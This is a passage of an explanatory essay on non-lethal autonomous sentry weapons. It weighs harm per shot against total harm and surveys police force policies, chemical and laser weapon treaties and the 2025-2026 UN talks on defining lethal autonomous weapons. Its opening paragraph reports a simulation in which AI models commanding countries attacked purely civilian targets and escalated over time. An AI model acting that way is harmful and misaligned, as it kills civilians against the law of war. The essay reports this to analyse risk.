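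In an experiment closer to war, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models, all now old, in charge of countries in 90 runs of a simulated air conflict. Each model attacked purely civilian targets in some runs. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The casualty figures are rough averages from past attacks, and a sentry does not plan air campaigns. But the εT calculation assumes that the risk per use never exceeds ε, and a system that becomes more aggressive during a long conflict could break that assumption without any change to its code.

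### How people adapt to a machine that cannot kill

Commanders and intruders also change their behavior once they know that an autonomous weapon won't kill. No study seems to have measured this effect, so the argument relies on reasoning and on evidence from other weapons.

Commanders may put a non-lethal sentry in places where they would never leave an automatic rifle, such as beside a footpath that children use. They may also withdraw the patrol that talked to people, or station riflemen behind the sentry to shoot whoever runs. None of this changes the risk from each shot the sentry fires. Such changes can happen quickly, as they did with tear gas in Vietnam.

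The people the sentry is meant to stop will adapt as well. Suppose two people a year would try to cross a fence guarded by rifles, and bullets would kill or seriously injure both. If 40 people a year would risk sponge rounds instead, and 6 per cent of them were seriously injured, as in Hubbs and Klinger's records, sponge rounds would seriously injure 2.4 people a year. The numbers of attempts are invented, but the example shows that losing deterrence could cancel the benefit, at least for serious injuries.

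Intruders can also wear thick coats, goggles or gas masks, or send unarmed people ahead to use up the ammunition. The army might respond with harder rounds, shorter firing distances or more gas. Experienced intruders would have protection against these measures, but a farmer who wandered too close would not.

Some adaptations to the rule would reduce harm. A cornered man who knows the machine won't kill him has less reason to shoot his way out. Commanders who know a sentry can't stop an armed attack would have to keep soldiers nearby, and those soldiers could also help the people the sentry injures.

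### What a limit on each use can still do

A limit on each use matters most when many machines fail at once. Suppose a faulty update makes all 1,000 sentries fire 40 rounds each, and every round hits a different person. If the sentries carry rifles that kill a quarter of the people they hit, about 10,000 people die. With less-lethal rounds that meet the 1 in 10,000 limit, about four die. Around 2,400 would be seriously injured at the 6 per cent rate, but the difference in deaths is a strong argument against putting bullets in machines that can all fail in the same way.

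The rule may also save lives in an ordinary year. With the same figures, a less-lethal weapon kills fewer people than a rifle unless it fires more than 2,500 times as often, which would take an enormous change in behaviour. In the εT example, though, each sentry fires 3,650 times a year, so it can kill as many people as a rifle sentry that fires about three times every two years. An army that trusted its rifle sentries to fire only in extreme cases might cause no more deaths by using them instead.

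The margin is much smaller for serious injuries, so an army that replaces rifles with sponge rounds can reduce deaths while increasing serious injuries.

A limit on each use protects people much less against gas. A limit based only on how poisonous tear gas is would have allowed every shot at Kanjuruhan.

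## Rules that could limit total harm

A non-lethal-only rule limits the harm from each use of a weapon, but not the other factors that determine total harm. Governments, courts and police chiefs have written rules for those factors, though mostly for weapons that a person fires.

| Rule | What it limits | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Police policies on Tasers and projectiles | Number of uses | Officers of that department |
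| Ban on tear gas in war | Context, and harm after incapacitation | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Ban on blinding lasers | One kind of injury | Countries that joined the protocol |
| Red Cross proposal on targets | Who the machine may fire at | Nobody yet |
| Payload limit | Harm per use | Whoever orders it for their own machines |
| UN principles on medical aid | Harm after incapacitation | Not binding |

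### When officers may fire

Police policies usually set the minimum level of resistance that justifies an electric shock. One department may let officers shock a man who pulls his arm away, while another makes them wait until he throws a punch.

Stricter policies seem to reduce police use of force. William Terrill and Eugene Paoline (2017) compared 3,340 uses of force in three American police departments and found that officers under the strictest policy used force less readily. The three cities differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. In a national sample of agencies, Frank Ferdik and colleagues (2014) found that stricter Taser policies were associated with fewer Taser uses, but that looser policies were associated with fewer fatal shootings. The second finding fits the rise in shootings that Monroe, Hatz and Eck found after courts restricted Tasers.

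If a stricter policy prevents 1,000 Taser uses but leads to one extra shooting, its effect on total deaths depends on how often Tasers kill. The policy reduces deaths if one in 500 uses is fatal, but increases them if only one in 10,000 is.

A sentry armed only with sponge rounds cannot resort to a gun. If its software holds fire, the intruder keeps going, and this leads to a shooting only if a soldier with a rifle is waiting behind the fence. A high threshold for using force therefore causes less harm at an isolated fence than in a street where an officer faces a man with a knife.

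Rules also work better when somebody checks whether they are followed. In 1972 New York's police department restricted when officers could fire their guns and set up a board to review the shots. James Fyfe (1979) found that the number of officers firing each week fell by about 30 per cent, and officers did not get hurt more often. Li Sian Goh (2020) studied American police departments where the federal government had intervened over misconduct. Police killings fell by about 29 per cent where a court had appointed a monitor, but did not clearly fall where the two sides settled without one. In Chicago, patrol officers' Taser use also halved just after retraining in 2012.

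A California law addresses nearly every part of the total harm. Since 2022, when breaking up a protest, police there may fire projectiles or gas only to defend against a threat to life or serious injury, or to bring a dangerous and unlawful situation under control. They have to try calmer methods first, give warnings and time to leave, avoid aiming at the head, get medical help to the injured and publish what they fired. Los Angeles police still fired 2,431 rounds in nine days of June 2025. They might have fired more without the law, but its exception for dangerous situations is wide. LAist reported that a judge later barred the department from using some of these weapons. Nobody seems to have measured how that order affected injuries.

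Software would apply a written threshold more consistently than officers do. But a camera can't measure whether someone is "dangerous", so engineers would have to replace that word with something it can detect, such as a long object in the person's hand. A farmer who carries a hoe to work would then meet the threshold every morning.

Some guidelines limit the total force used on one person. In 2011, the Police Executive Research Forum, an American association of police chiefs, advised that shocking someone for more than 15 seconds, continuously or in total, may increase the risk of death or serious injury. A robot could count those seconds exactly. A 15-second limit would stop it from shocking a crawling man for half an hour, but it could still shock any number of people.

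Requiring every shot to be reported does less to prevent harm directly, but without reports nobody can work out the risk. Soldiers and police in Northern Ireland fired about 125,000 rubber and plastic bullets between 1970 and 2005 and killed 17 people with them, or about one person for every 7,400 rounds. The death rate per round was low, but the number of rounds was very large. The last death was in 1989. Police now refer every firing to an independent ombudsman, but the 1998 peace agreement probably explains most of the fall in use.

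### Why police may use tear gas and soldiers may not

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, but allows them for law enforcement, including riot control. This looks backwards if only harm per use matters, since a soldier with a mask will probably suffer less than a demonstrator with asthma.

The ban makes more sense in the context of a whole battle. Soldiers who smell gas can't tell at once which gas it is, and they may respond with something worse. French troops used tear gas in the first months of the First World War, and Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that armies can easily recognise a rule against all gas, whereas allowing some gas leads to arguments about how much and where. Gas also helps other weapons to kill, as it did in Vietnam and, on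 the evidence so far, in Ukraine, whereas police who use it to disperse a crowd don't normally fire artillery at the people who run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates the circumstances in which a weapon is used, which a non-lethal-only rule ignores. Its weak point is that it bans riot control agents as a "method of warfare" without defining that term. A 1975 American executive order lets the president approve tear gas in defensive operations that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war or protecting convoys behind the lines from terrorists. An American commander might argue that this covers an autonomous sentry using tear gas at a depot far from the front. Using the same sentry to gas enemy troops and expose them to mortars would clearly break the convention.

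Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have tightened its law enforcement exception since the Moscow theatre siege. In 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10, that law enforcement does not justify spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which include the opioids Russian forces used in the siege.

Football's governing body, FIFA, forbids crowd control gas in stadiums. Its rules don't bind national police forces, and officers at Kanjuruhan fired gas anyway. A machine could follow this kind of rule better than most other rules, because designers can store the outline of a stadium and stop the gas launcher from firing inside it. It is harder to write software that recognises a method of warfare.

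### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though blinding is not lethal. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons conflicts with the assumption behind a non-lethal-only rule, that any injury short of death is an improvement. The ban may also have worked. Several countries were developing blinding lasers in the 1990s, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale against enemy soldiers since. Nobody can say how many would have done so without the ban, but it came before armies depended on the weapon.

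The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind. Armies may still use dazzling lasers, which are meant to overwhelm someone's sight briefly, as long as they take feasible precautions against permanent blindness. The sentry whose training favoured a dazzling laser, because only deaths counted against its budget, could therefore comply with the protocol and still blind people by accident. A rule that counted blindings as well as deaths would include these injuries, whatever the designers had intended.

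### Keeping people off the target list

Rules could also stop machines from choosing people as targets at all. The 1997 Ottawa Convention does this for one kind of weapon by banning anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The ban includes mines that only incapacitate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants similar wording for autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus is a military target only while it carries troops, and an autonomous weapon could strike it after it has returned to its usual route.

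The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk breaking the laws of war. It is concerned about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons to spread to policing, where they would probably break the human rights standard that force must be a last resort. At the UN talks in August 2026, Sri Lanka called for an unconditional ban on systems designed to target people, and the Holy See also wanted a ban. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, has asked for the same, including in *Box I*, its September 2025 statement to the talks.

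In the crowd of 100,000 with 10 armed people, such a ban would prevent all 100 mistaken shots, but the machine would do nothing about the armed people unless a person stepped in. Machines that attack vehicles, such as the anti-ship missile on Canning's list, would still put crews and bystanders at risk.

Judging by the record on mines, a ban seems able to reduce harm even if the largest armies don't join, but members may leave when they feel threatened. Monitors recorded about 25 people a day killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999, when the Ottawa Convention's ban on anti-personnel mines came into force, and about nine a day in 2013, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Clearance and the end of several wars contributed to the fall. The count has since risen, to more than 6,000 people in 2024, or over 16 a day. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,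 Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026.

### The case against binding rules

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for banning such weapons in advance. It told a meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm that humanitarian law addresses, and that each country should decide for itself how people control them, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

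Türkiye's objection is more legal. In a statement the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, it accepted the experts' text only as a technical reference that creates no new obligations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and doesn't want a later document to bind it to that treaty's terms. It also insisted that control doesn't require a person to direct the weapon at every moment. Earlier in the week, it had said that a weapon facing jamming or a cyber-attack may need some autonomy to finish its mission or defend itself.

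India worries that rules on the components of these weapons could hold back civilian technology, because most of them have peaceful uses. Ukraine, which supports the text as a basis, reminded the other delegations that any instrument's effectiveness will be limited by countries' readiness to accept it.

Ukraine's point is the hardest to answer, because a treaty that the main users refuse to join will not limit how often their machines fire. The withdrawals from the Ottawa landmine treaty also show that members may leave when they feel threatened. Russia's point about reducing harm is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't account for how often armies would fire. The laws of war won't necessarily limit that. They require commanders to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for each attack, but not to count the total harm from a year of firing sponge rounds.

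Bangladesh used security to argue the opposite. Its delegate said that countries accept limits when the limits serve them better than the weapon does, so it is prudent to negotiate before the technology overtakes what the experts have agreed. The blinding laser protocol fits this view, since few armies had much to give up.

### Limits in the hardware

Any army can adopt a payload limit without a treaty by buying machines that physically can't fire a lethal round, but the limit is only as reliable as the machines' parts.

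Many launchers are poor candidates for a non-lethal-only rule because they can also fire lethal rounds. American soldiers can fire a 40-millimetre sponge round from the same launcher as a high-explosive grenade, and a shotgun that takes bean bags also takes buckshot. Police forces often paint their bean-bag shotguns orange to prevent mix-ups, but live shells still fit. In Portland, Oregon, in 2011, an officer loaded live shells into his bean-bag shotgun by mistake and badly wounded a man.

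An air-powered launcher is a better safeguard because it cannot fire an ordinary cartridge. But this restricts only the type of round, not the harm it can do. In 2004, Boston police fired this type of launcher into a crowd celebrating a baseball victory. A pellet hit Victoria Snelgrove, a 21-year-old student, in the eye and killed her.

Software settings are easier to change than hardware. Suppose an army has 1,000 sentries that hold both sponge rounds and bullets, with a setting that blocks the bullets. One command could lift the block on all of them overnight, and an inspector who visited the week before would have no reason to suspect it. If the sentries instead have air-powered launchers that can't fire bullets, somebody has to replace 1,000 launchers by hand, which takes time and is hard to hide.

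One Taser power pack cuts off the shock after five seconds, but the officer can then start another shock, so the cutoff doesn't limit the total. Engineers could give a sentry weapon a 20-round magazine that a soldier has to refill, which would limit it to 20 shots between refills without any software. This is probably the simplest cumulative limit.

### Do the current rules cover weapons that only incapacitate?

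The American directive on autonomous weapons explicitly covers non-lethal force. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in a footnote (Sari 2026) that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it leaves to the operator. Still, the commander chooses the time and area, and the directive sets no maximum number of shots. It binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to city police.

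The UN human rights office published guidance on less-lethal weapons in policing in 2020. It advises police to aim projectiles at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent person who threatens imminent injury, and to avoid irritants where people have no way out. UN principles from 1990 require officers to get medical aid to anyone they injure as soon as possible, which is one of the few rules on what happens after incapacitation. Both documents assume that an officer is present, and neither is binding. In a 2016 report on protests, two UN human rights experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, with no exception for non-lethal ones.

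At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments disagree about whether "lethal" excludes machines that only incapacitate. If it does, armies could avoid any future treaty by following a non-lethal-only rule. An army could load its autonomous sentries with sponge rounds and escape any limits the treaty set on targets, area and number of engagements. Switching to sponge rounds would not itself limit any of these.

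The talks' group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. This description doesn't mention killing, and a later part adds that using such a system "in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example to cause injury, "does not exclude it from this characterization". The chair had removed an earlier passage that defined "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks.

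This wording probably covers the depot sentry, because sponge rounds sometimes kill. It may not cover a machine that could never kill. The clause about loss of life concerns lethal weapons that someone can use without killing, so a government could argue that a weapon unable to kill is outside that category.

On 31 August 2026 several governments tried to limit the draft's main sentence to killing or lethal force. Russia proposed the words "causing death to a person", the United States and India preferred "with lethal force", and China wanted to cover only weapons designed to kill people. Russia argued that the experts had a mandate to discuss lethal weapons, and that the draft also covered attacks that damaged only infrastructure. France answered that the laws of war contain no concept of lethality, and Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do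 to its stated purpose. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is the transcript of that morning's exchanges. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations, Panama objected that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

China's wording would have excluded the depot sentry because its makers designed it not to kill. Russia's wording could have made coverage depend on whether somebody died, which nobody knows until after the shot.

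In March 2025, Israel had given a different reason for keeping "lethal", saying that including non-lethal force could draw in policing, which is outside the convention's mandate and expertise (United Nations, *2nd Meeting*, 2025). This is a fair point, since the convention deals with armed conflict. It also means that even the broadest definition there would leave police robots to national law and human rights standards.

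On 4 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the group's understanding that its definition depends on capability, including how a system engages its target. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On this reading the sentry's makers can't exempt it by calling it non-lethal. The group adopted its final report by consensus that day.

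### What the UN text would limit

The December draft came closer than any other international text to limiting the number of uses. It recommended, but did not require, that governments restrict the scale of an operation, including its duration, its area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". It gave no figures, so a commander could comply while allowing each sentry 10,000 engagements.

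Duration matters partly because a decision to attack goes out of date. Brazil gave the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds its target. If it can circle for hours or days, the situation may change completely after an operator chooses the target. Brazil therefore proposed that a system should fall outside the definition only if people choose the time and circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. Germany, Ireland and Panama liked the idea.

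The July draft also stopped restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a change the ICRC complained about. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph because some governments rejected its use of "shall", which is treaty language, and a softer word might have weakened existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, whose December version would have barred governments from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Austria later said that a few delegations had introduced many of the changes at the last minute.

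The consensus report recommended that the convention's review conference endorse the text, without deciding whether it would ever become binding. The conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and the United States favoured voluntary norms.

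On 21 November the governments gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the legal news service Jurist, they will decide only after the drafting ends whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that it was not a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

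Until then, the only limits on how many people an army's non-lethal sentries may shoot in a year are the general laws of war and whatever the army decides for itself.
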